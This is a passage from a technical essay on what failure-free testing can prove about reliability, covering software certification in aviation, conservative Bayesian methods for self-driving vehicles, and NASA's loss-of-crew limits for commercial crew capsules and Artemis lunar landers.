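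NASA certification also covers the company's management systems, design, analysis, testing and handling of risk, and a rocket can qualify with fewer flights if NASA's engineers review it in more depth. This is sensible, because a review can find a weak joint that happened to survive 14 flights. But three straight successes demonstrate a reliability of only 79% at 50% confidence, compared with 95% for 14. To make up the difference, the review would have to count for 11 successes. That number would be an untested judgement, like the credit that Cross and Vesely give for good assurance work.

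### Trials that resemble the real use

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same failure probability as real use. Suppose 5% of a factory's batches are bad and every unit in a bad batch fails. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many batches the tested units come from. If a tester takes 299 units from a single batch, there is a 95% chance that they all work, and the result looks like proof of 99% reliability. If the units come from 299 different batches, the chance that they all work is less than one in four million.

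Trials can also be independent but too easy. If a share s of real uses happens under conditions that the tests never included, the failure probability in service is

p = (1 − s) × (failure probability under tested conditions) + s × (failure probability under untested conditions)

Suppose 808 successes show that the failure probability p is below 1 in 270 under the tested conditions. If 2% of real flights meet a condition the tests didn't cover, such as an unusual wind, and half of those flights fail, the upper limit on the failure probability for real flights rises to about 1 in 73.

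Rocket ground tests differ in what they leave out. In a qualification test, engineers expose one or a few units to vibration, heat and pressure harsher than they expect in flight. Passing shows that the design has some margin but reveals little about the variation between units, particularly if technicians built the test unit with unusual care. In a static firing, clamps hold the rocket down while its engines run. This leaves out the effect of flight acceleration on the propellant, the thinning of the surrounding air, and stage separation.

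Harsh tests can replace many mild ones when a part's behavior varies smoothly with stress. A bracket that holds two tonnes will almost certainly hold one. Software usually lacks this continuity, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program may handle the largest number anyone can enter but crash on zero, so there is no obvious harsher test that covers the rest. Testers have to choose inputs at random in the proportions that real users will produce, and a program's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another.

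Simulation lets testers run millions of trials, but it contains only the physics and faults that its programmers put in. A million simulated flights without failure would show that the simulated rocket fails less than about three times in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the simulation omits a fault that destroys one real flight in ten, the real rocket's failure probability is at least 0.5% on average, more than a thousand times higher. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment and about how to tell right answers from wrong ones then limited what anyone could conclude. For instance, if testers overlook half of all failures, 299 apparent successes show only that p is below 2%.

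According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, earlier customers' hours of operation count as evidence of reliability only if the customers ran exactly the same version of the software, their environment and inputs matched the intended use, and they would have noticed every failure. Few regularly updated products could meet the first condition for long.

### Failure rates too low to test

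In civil aviation, a system failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system just met this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is not excessive.

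For a system that runs continuously with a failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), and the zero-failure formula becomes

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

With λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour and 95% confidence, the required failure-free test time t is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one copy. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies only about 100 million hours before it retires. Even if it had no failures in that time, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 30 times the requirement.

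In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered an even stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy of such a system would run for 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one. Butler and Finelli then examined ways a developer might hope to avoid such a long test.

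One was a reliability growth model, fitted to data from an experiment in which testers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line fitted to these results reached the required level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line holds while the failure probability falls by another 12 powers of ten, an assumption that favors the growth model.

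Testing faster than real time helps only if the system acts rarely. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so each ten-hour flight involves at least 360,000 chances to fail. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. Butler and Finelli excluded such systems because they were writing about real-time control, but the exception matters for equipment that acts only in emergencies.

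The other hope was redundancy, which engineers use to build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing several copies and taking the majority output. Suppose three separately written programs each give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two are wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If their failures are not independent, the chance could be anything up to about 1%.

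John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, which would cause shared failures even if the programmers hadn't copied one another. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version gets 7% of those wrong and everything else right. Each version then fails on 0.07% of inputs, as in the experiment. Two such versions would fail together about once in 20,000 inputs, compared with about once in 2 million if their failures were independent.

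A feasible test also cannot rule out rare joint failures. If they happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none, and a developer who assumed that failures were independent might then claim a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one. For electronic hardware, engineers can support that assumption with physical separation and separate power supplies. It is harder to support for software, because separate teams of programmers have similar educations, work from the same specification and face the same hard inputs.

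Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It must already have run for a billion hours to have an even chance of lasting another billion. A developer's good record adds little assurance. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, a uniform prior still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one isn't reliable enough. Few developers could know that their first ten products were that reliable.

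### How aviation certifies what it cannot test

Airliners fly with such software every day, although their makers did not test it for hundreds of thousands of years. The usual reply to the statistical argument is that regulators have never relied on tests of this kind.

Aircraft certification relies partly on design rules. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance for large aircraft, designers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They must also show that dangerous combinations of failures are extremely improbable, which the guidance puts at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. To do this, they combine techniques such as backups, physical separation, crew warnings and limits on the damage a failure can cause. The FAA treats the calculated probability as a supplement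 to engineering judgement, and meeting the numerical target is not necessarily enough for approval.

The main evidence for software's reliability is how people developed and checked it. Under DO-178B, for many years the standard guidelines for aircraft software, a developer met a list of objectives, such as tracing every requirement through to the code and testing it. *Verification & Assurance*, by the computer scientist John Rushby, lists 57 objectives for software whose failure rate should be below 10⁻⁵ per hour, 65 for 10⁻⁷ and 66 for 10⁻⁹, so the last hundredfold reduction adds only one objective. Rushby's *High-Assurance SW* describes the required tests as local checks that the code is correct; they don't randomly sample real use. It estimates that statistical testing can practically demonstrate a failure probability as low as about 1 in 1,000 per use.

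Littlewood and Strigini criticized the authorities for demanding a very low failure probability, finding that nobody could prove it, and adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Airline experience gives the authorities some support. Rushby reports that the Airbus A320 family flew about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. But by the formula above, an observer with no prior opinion would give the family a 50% chance of another 100 million hours without such a failure and a 9% chance of another billion. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby concludes that the hours alone support a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, so confidence that the fleet will avoid such a failure for the rest of its life must rest on other evidence.

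He suggests that careful development makes it likely that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Software without faults does not fail however long it runs, so evidence of careful development can support claims about a billion hours of operation, which a short test cannot. His suggestion also helps explain the final reviews, which seldom find anything. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) note that nobody expects these reviews to reveal faults, and that finding some would cast serious doubt on the development process.

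This is the best defence of aviation practice, but its strength depends on how often carefully developed software is free of dangerous faults, which the industry has not measured. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A proof also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so it cannot show that the description is right. Littlewood and Strigini rejected using their own argument to defend the existing rules. They argued that if the evidence gives only limited confidence in a system before it enters service, a risk assessment should show that.

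Design rules also protect passengers only when manufacturers apply them correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that pushed the nose down acted on readings from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The software did what its specification required, so more testing against that specification would not have helped. Congress later ordered changes to certification, and the FAA's guidance now puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots must respond to them. Past success is weaker evidence for new kinds of system. Rushby warned in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that aircraft systems were becoming more closely connected, which made certification harder.

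Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. In 1991, British nuclear regulators drafted guidance that barred safety cases from assuming that critical software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is feasible for a shutdown system that acts rarely and responds quickly. If a separate system built with different technology fails in only 1 in 1,000 of the cases where the software fails, both fail on 1 demand in 10 million, the level that Littlewood and Strigini give for the protection system at the Sizewell B reactor. The engineers must still justify the 1 in 1,000, but a simple hard-wired circuit is much less likely than a second program to share a fault with the software.

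## What failure-free testing supports when the prior is only partly known

Good development practice and a clean test record are both evidence that a system is reliable. Bayesian inference can combine them, but it requires a prior distribution over all possible values of the failure probability. An assessor who has reviewed a design rarely knows enough to defend a full distribution, but can more realistically defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per use.

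### Why convenient priors can mislead

When the prior is only partly known, analysts often use a uniform or Jeffreys prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody has justified.

If a system has completed 3,000 runs without a failure, a uniform prior gives 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.001, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 99%. A third prior might give the same weight as the uniform prior to failure probabilities of 0.0001 or less, but put all its remaining weight just above 0.001. With that prior, the same 3,000 runs give only 0.15% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001.

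The uniform prior does so much better because it makes values just above 0.001 no more likely than values just below it. This is a substantive claim about the system, and an assessor who chose the prior for convenience has no evidence for it.

### The worst prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and four colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor specifies only as much of the prior as the evidence supports. The method then finds the prior least favourable to the system among all those consistent with that partial specification.

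In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, usually the target the developers were aiming for. The claim to be tested is that the failure probability is at most p, a less demanding figure. (In this section, p is the claimed bound, not the unknown failure probability itself.)

For a clean record, the worst prior has just two points. The belief θ could lie anywhere from 0 to ε, and the least favourable place is exactly ε, where a clean record is least likely. The remaining belief, 1 − θ, goes just above p. There the claim is false, but only barely, so the system has the best possible chance of passing the tests anyway. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is therefore at least

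θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is 0.905 if the failure probability per run is ε and 0.368 if it is p. The confidence after those runs is 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or about 0.957. After 3,000 clean runs it is 0.993. The table shows how much the confidence depends on θ.

| Prior confidence θ | After 1,000 clean runs | After 3,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
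|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 99% | 830 |

The classical zero-failure formula requires about 3,000 runs for the same claim. In this example, the conservative method needs fewer runs whenever θ is above about 0.56.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

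A new rocket makes too few flights to raise confidence in its reliability by much. If engineers are 50% confident that its failure probability is at most 2%, the confidence that it is at most 10% rises from 50% to 52% after one successful flight and to 70% after ten.

Testing adds nothing if ε equals p, because the two powers in the formula are then equal and cancel, leaving θ for any n. In the worst case, a good system has a failure probability of exactly ε and a bad one has a failure probability just above ε, so no test can distinguish them. If p is less than ε, the worst-case confidence is zero. An assessor therefore needs some prior confidence in a stricter bound than the one the tests are meant to support.

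### When the runs may not be independent

Like the zero-failure formula, this one assumes that runs are independent. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, reported a belief that this assumption has a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, but said this needed further study. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that the effect can be very large.

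Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. If the two are equal, the runs are independent. If the second is higher, failures tend to cluster, as they might when a self-driving car hits sudden bad weather or when a first failure corrupts a program's memory. The assessor states θ and also a degree of belief φ that the runs are positively correlated in this way.

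In the worst case, this belief φ belongs to a system whose failure probability is just above p and whose runs are perfectly correlated, so that it either always works or always fails. Such a system has a probability of 1 − p of never failing in any test, however long. As long as φ is less than 1 − θ, the confidence after n clean runs is very nearly

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + φ(1 − p)]

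The next table uses the earlier values of θ, ε and p to compare an assessor who is certain of independence with one who has 1% doubt about it.

| Clean runs | Certain of independence | φ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

With the doubt, confidence peaks after about 4,500 clean runs and then falls. In the worst case, even the good system fails once in 10,000 runs, so it would have less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 without a failure. A record that clean begins to look like a sign of faulty tests. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may all be easy, the procedure for generating them may miss the inputs that cause failure, or the equipment may not recognise a failure.

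The same fall occurs with other numbers. Salako and Zhao show that any belief in positive correlation, however small, eventually undermines confidence if the assessor has no reason to think the system might be free of faults. In one of their examples, with 100,000 failure-free tests, raising φ from zero to less than 0.5% increased the 99% upper bound on the failure probability from about 0.00005 to 0.1. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), a companion paper, found that assuming independence makes little difference at first but can eventually give the most optimistic answer consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

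A simple enough system might have no faults, which would explain a long clean record without correlation. Salako and Zhao give the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is fault-free. Setting ε = 0 in the formula stops the confidence from falling, but it levels off at about θ / (θ + φ) instead of approaching certainty. To reach 95%, θ must be at least 19 times φ, so this assessor's belief in correlation could be no more than about 3.7%. If φ is as large as 1 − θ, clean tests add practically nothing.

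Oddly, a few failures can help. They show that the tests can reveal a failure, which rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty if enough successes follow, though the number needed may be very large. Some assessors can never approach certainty. If the failures are isolated and φ is at least as large as θ, the worst-case confidence stays at zero whatever the later results.

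This result is more pessimistic than most engineers' doubts would justify, because the method treats any belief in correlation as a belief in perfect correlation. An assessor who can rule out strong correlation should say so. In the example above, the fall disappears if the chance that one failure follows another is below about 90%. Checking the test equipment, for instance by feeding it known failures, would also reduce φ directly and might help more than another 10,000 clean runs.

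### Predicting the next uses

An operator may care less about a bound on the failure probability than about whether the system will complete its next job. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the worst-case probability that a system will handle its next m demands correctly, given its record so far.

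Under a uniform prior, a system that has handled 4,602 demands without failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46. Salako and Muhammad kept only three numbers from that prior: the probabilities that the failure probability lies below one in a million, above a second cut-off, or between the two. They set the second cut-off at values between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those three numbers, the system needs between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands to reach the same 99% chance, roughly ten times as many.

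Passing 4,602 demands without a failure is not enough, because a system that fails once in 4,200 demands has about a one in three chance of doing so. Such a system has a 1.1% chance of failing during the next 46 demands, slightly more than the prediction allows. The uniform prior gives such systems little weight, but the three numbers alone do not rule them out.

A single failure can make further testing pointless. Suppose the assessor has stated only one cut-off for the probability of failure per demand, with some belief that the true value is below it and the rest that it is above. In the worst case, all the belief below the cut-off is in a perfect system, which the failure rules out, and the rest is in a system that fails almost every time. The predicted chance of success is then zero, however many successes follow. A second cut-off helps only if it is low enough. For a 99% chance of handling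 46 demands, it must be below about 1 in 4,600, because in the worst case after a failure, the system's failure probability is at least as high as the second cut-off.

After repairing a fault, a developer may want to restart the count, as in a demonstration test. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Bev Littlewood and David Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. One failure then doubles the total demands required under the uniform prior to about 9,200, and raises the total under the conservative priors to between 52,000 and 63,000.

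### Building confidence through early operation

Few developers can run tens of thousands of realistic tests before release, so many start with a small pilot and expand it if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to calculate how fast the pilot can expand, using self-driving vehicles as an example.

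The assessor states only the probability that the vehicle has no dangerous design fault. Conservative inference then gives the "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the chance of no accident stays above a chosen level. The horizon is a multiple of the accident-free operation so far. For 95% confidence, the multiples are:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no fault needed |
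|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

With a prior probability of 92%, two clean months with a fixed fleet support another ten. A growing fleet accumulates vehicle-months faster, so the same evidence supports less calendar time. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and evidence that supports k times as many further vehicle-months supports only √(k + 1) − 1 times as many further calendar months. For k = 5 this multiple is 1.45, so two clean months support about 2.9 more.

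In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for 24 months without an accident. These 120 vehicle-months of experience support 600 more, enough for the same five vehicles to run for another ten years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year would extend this to 15 months. A regulator could use this calculation to justify limiting the rate of expansion and to choose the limit.

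Before the first trip there is no past operation to extrapolate from, so the decision to start rests entirely on prior belief. Bishop and colleagues describe this decision as a gamble. If the probability of no fault is 92%, the chance of an accident in the first few trips could be as high as 8%, because the prior doesn't limit how likely a faulty vehicle is to crash. The chance of an accident over the whole life of the fleet is also at most 8%, since a fault-free vehicle never causes one. A small pilot reduces the number of people exposed before a fault is discovered, but not the chance that a fault exists. Some of the people exposed may be other road users who never agreed to take part.

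The prior can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention two expensively developed space systems. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

A single accident reduces the calculated confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a vehicle is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a serious warning. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents, and the method as it stands can't account for them. The method also assumes that neither the vehicles nor their surroundings change, which is reasonable for a driverless truck in a mine but not for a car whose maker updates its software every few weeks. The carmaker would have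 to show that each update leaves the car at least as safe as before.

### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic?

The worst-case priors are artificial, since no engineer believes that a system's failure probability is either exactly 0.0001 or just above 0.001. Such priors can produce absurd results. Bishop and colleagues give an example of a prediction they call "neither useful nor credible". If an assessor states only some confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001, the worst-case prediction is still no better than 0.001 after a billion failure-free runs. A system with that failure probability would have practically no chance of completing even 100,000 runs without failing.

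Salako and Muhammad reply that the worst prior shows which unfavourable possibilities the stated evidence does not rule out, and is not meant to describe what the assessor believes. If the result looks absurd, the assessor presumably knows something else about the system and should add it to the stated evidence.

One more statement about the prior can make a large difference. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 and wants to prove that same bound. With only this statement, failure-free testing does not raise the worst-case confidence, as shown above. But if the assessor can also defend 50% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million, the worst-case confidence in the original bound rises from 90% to 95% after 10,000 failure-free runs and to 99% after 30,000. As the assessor adds more statements, the result approaches that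 of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a full prior.

The pessimism also matters less if the worst-case figure satisfies the regulator. Every other prior that fits the assessor's statements gives at least as much confidence, so there is no need to argue about the prior's shape. If the figure does not satisfy the regulator, the stated evidence is insufficient, but as with a high upper confidence limit, this does not show that the system is dangerous.

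A more serious weakness is that the method makes worst-case assumptions about everything except θ, which it takes as given. Suppose an assessor claims 90% confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%. In the first example, 830 clean runs would appear to give 95% confidence in the bound, but the correct worst-case figure would be 68%. The best evidence for θ would be the developer's record with similar systems, but turning that record into a probability requires another prior, as in the earlier example of ten reliable products in ten attempts.

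The method can also be too optimistic if the data are poor. A safety monitor in a self-driving car may fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should, and a log that records only "failure" does not distinguish the two. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. Sorting the failures takes work because, when the monitor brakes and no crash follows, an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to decide whether the braking was necessary.

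## Certifying crewed spacecraft with few or no flights

NASA limits the probability that a flight kills its crew, and a company that wants to carry the agency's astronauts must show that its vehicle is within the limit. Flights alone can't show this, because it would take 808 flights without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 270, so companies calculate the risk. NASA also sets design rules and usually wants uncrewed test flights.

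### What a loss-of-crew requirement limits

Commercial Crew is the programme under which NASA buys flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX and Boeing. As *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* explains, its "loss of crew" includes permanent disability as well as death, and one casualty is enough. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) sets these limits for a 210-day mission:

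| Outcome | Highest mean probability |
|---|---|
| Loss of crew, whole mission, with no credit for inspections by the station | 1 in 200 |
| Loss of crew, ascent and entry combined | 1 in 500 |
| Loss of mission | 1 in 55 |

Loss of mission covers an aborted launch, a failure to dock, an early return and any loss of crew.

A company meets each limit by submitting a probabilistic risk assessment with a low enough result. It doesn't need any successful flights to do this, and some of the inputs are assumptions. For example, NASA had not settled how it would rescue a crew stranded at the station by a faulty capsule, so it told analysts to assume that a rescue would work 97% to 99% of the time, provided the rescue capsule re-entered safely.

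The limits apply to the mean of the analysts' probability distribution, which is also the chance of losing the crew on the next flight. Suppose the analysts think there is a 90% chance that a capsule's risk is 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance that a design flaw makes it 1 in 30. The mean is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.033 = 0.0042, or 1 in 236, so the capsule passes. If they put the chance of a flaw at 15%, the mean is 1 in 171 and the capsule fails. The possible flaw accounts for nearly four-fifths of the 1 in 236 risk, so the result depends mostly on how likely the analysts think it is that there are problems they haven't found.

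### Reconciling 1 in 270 with 1 in 200

Most accounts of Commercial Crew give the overall limit as 1 in 270. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (2015), NASA took that figure from Constellation, its cancelled Moon programme, so that commercial flights would be as safe as Constellation's. Further studies concluded that the companies couldn't meet it, mainly because small meteoroids and orbital debris might damage a capsule during its months at the station. In March 2015 NASA changed the limit and the method of checking it so that the figure would measure how well the design itself withstands debris.

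The two figures are consistent if 1 in 270 includes the benefit of inspecting the docked capsule for damage and 1 in 200 does not. NASA's estimate for Crew Dragon's first crewed flight supports this reading. Business Insider (2020) reported that estimate, which included credit for inspections, as a 1 in 276 chance of loss of crew.

Ascent and entry together are allowed a risk of 1 in 500, or 0.2%. That leaves 0.3% for the time in orbit if the limit for the whole mission is 1 in 200 (0.5%), and 0.17% if it is 1 in 270 (0.37%). To meet the stricter limit, inspections and the repairs or rescues that follow must remove about 43% of the risk in orbit. The 1 in 200 that NASA's inspector general now cites therefore need not mean a more dangerous mission, but it does shift part of the work of reducing risk from the company to the station.

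The limits for ascent and entry have changed too, or officials have described them differently. Boing Boing (2011) quoted Ed Mango, the programme's manager, as giving separate limits of 1 in 500 for ascent and 1 in 500 for entry. He wanted to stop companies from using a very safe ascent to excuse weaker protection elsewhere. But a vehicle that barely met both limits would have a combined risk of 1 in 250, which exceeds the 1 in 270 limit even without any risk from time in orbit. The 2017 document applies 1 in 500 to the two phases together.

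In May 2017 NASA's outside safety panel found that neither company had met the 1 in 270 limit. *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements* reported that by September 2018 executives of both companies believed they had. Neither company had yet flown a person to orbit, so the change came from redesign, ground tests and analysis.

The flights since then provide little evidence about the calculation's accuracy. A June 2026 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, counts 12 crewed missions by Crew Dragon. With no loss among them, the 95% upper limit on the risk per flight is 22%. Twelve safe flights would be only 1.4 times as likely if the risk were 1 in 270 as if it were 1 in 30.

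### What human-rating adds

Human-rating is NASA's certification that a system is fit to carry people. The calculated probability is one part of it. The rest is mostly design rules that apply whatever that probability is.

The main rule is failure tolerance: the vehicle must survive the failure of a part. In 1998 NASA wanted critical systems to tolerate two faults, or one where two was impractical. Its current standard requires tolerance of at least one failure, and designers analyze whether more is needed. For Commercial Crew, the systems that steer a capsule home must tolerate two failures, or one if the backup is of a different kind. A different kind of backup is less likely to share the flaw that made the first system fail. Some parts, such as the hull, can't have a backup, so NASA accepts extra strength and strict manufacturing standards instead.

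Companies can't use the escape system to satisfy this rule, although they can count it when they calculate the probability of losing the crew. A rocket that depends on a single valve therefore breaks the rule even if the crew would probably escape when the valve sticks.

NASA also requires that the crew be able to take manual control, but it waived part of this requirement for Crew Dragon, whose cargo version had been flying for years. Uncrewed test flights usually come first, but NASA has sometimes flown people after few or none. Stahl (2026) recalls in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that astronauts flew on the Shuttle's first orbital flight and on the third Saturn V, even though the second Saturn V had had engine trouble.

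Rules that require backups are useful for a new vehicle because an inspector can check whether a valve has a backup without knowing the failure probability p. But someone still has to understand the hardware. Boeing's Starliner carried two astronauts to the station in June 2024, and on the approach its thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Type A is NASA's most serious class of mishap. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* says investigators found that Boeing's design let the propulsion hardware run outside the conditions in which engineers had qualified it. They also found that NASA's hands-off management had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently, and that its wish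 to keep two suppliers had influenced its view of the risk.

The inspector general adds that NASA was overconfident because Boeing had long experience and was using parts that had already flown. Cross and Vesely lower a new rocket's failure probability for the same reasons. The mishap shows how this adjustment can mislead, although one case doesn't show that it is wrong on average. A thruster's record on other spacecraft doesn't provide a failure rate for temperatures or firing patterns it wasn't exposed to there. Starliner's next flight will carry only cargo.

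### How an escape system separates loss of crew from loss of mission

As in the earlier examples, the crew's risk during ascent is roughly the rocket's failure probability times the chance that the escape system then fails. Suppose a company allots half of the 1 in 500 limit to ascent, or 1 in 1,000. The worse its rocket, the better its escape system must be:

| Rocket's failure probability | Escapes that must succeed |
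|---|---|
| 10% (early flights, experienced developers) | 99% |
| 2% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 0.15% (Falcon 9 since the 2015 failure) | 33% |

A new rocket can meet the limit only if its escape system almost never fails. Demonstrating 99% reliability at 95% confidence would take 299 escapes without a failure. SpaceX ran two full-scale tests before it flew a crew, one from the launch pad and one in flight. The limit is much easier to meet with a rocket that already has a long flight record.

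NASA estimated a 1 in 60 chance of loss of mission for Crew Dragon's first crewed flight and a 1 in 276 chance of loss of crew. By these estimates, the crew would survive roughly four out of five failed missions.

An escape tower can't help during re-entry, when a capsule has one heat shield and no other way down. If the shield fails badly enough to destroy the capsule, both the mission and the crew are lost.

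### The 2026 audit of the lunar landers

NASA accepts much more risk for flights to the Moon. In March 2026 its inspector general published an audit of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the lunar surface. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives the risk thresholds for the first two landings as 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. That leaves about 1 in 120 for the rest of the mission, including launch and return to Earth.

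The audit compares these thresholds with other programmes, but the numbers are of different kinds.

| Missions | Loss of crew | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Crew | 1 in 200 | Limit, without station inspections |
| First Artemis landings | 1 in 30 | Limit |
| Shuttle | 1 in 70 | Record of two losses in 135 flights |
| Apollo | 1 in 10 | Estimate |

Apollo's flight record alone could not establish that the risk to a crew was 1 in 10. No crew died on its 11 crewed flights (a fire killed three astronauts during a test on the ground), but at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, there is a 31% chance of 11 flights without a crew death. The Artemis limit is a target and the true risk may be higher, so the table does not show that an Artemis landing will be three times as safe as Apollo. New Space Economy reports that current estimates put SpaceX's lander within the thresholds. But the audit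 warns that Shuttle managers believed the risk was 1 in 100 when it was nearer 1 in 10. If NASA flew ten landings at exactly the 1 in 30 limit, it would have a 29% chance of losing at least one crew.

SpaceX and Blue Origin must each land a vehicle on the Moon without people before astronauts use one, and the inspector general's main criticism is that these test vehicles will differ from the crewed ones. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) describes the differences. The tests need not include life support, airlocks or the elevator that lowers astronauts 115 feet from SpaceX's cabin to the ground. The test landers will also be lighter and need less propellant, so no test will include the full series of refuelling flights. SpaceX's lander must lift off from the Moon but need not reach orbit, while Blue Origin's must reach orbit. Neither has to return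 and dock with another spacecraft. NASA officials replied that they had left out life support after weighing risk, cost and schedule.

Some of these gaps matter more to the crew than others. SpaceX expects to need 10 to 20 tanker flights to fuel one lander. If each tanker had a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 15 flights would be 26%. But the company will fuel the lander and send it to lunar orbit before the astronauts arrive, so losing a tanker would delay the mission or, at worst, end it. The elevator plays no part in getting to the Moon, but if it jams, the crew currently has no other way back into the cabin. A successful uncrewed landing without an elevator would leave that risk unchanged.

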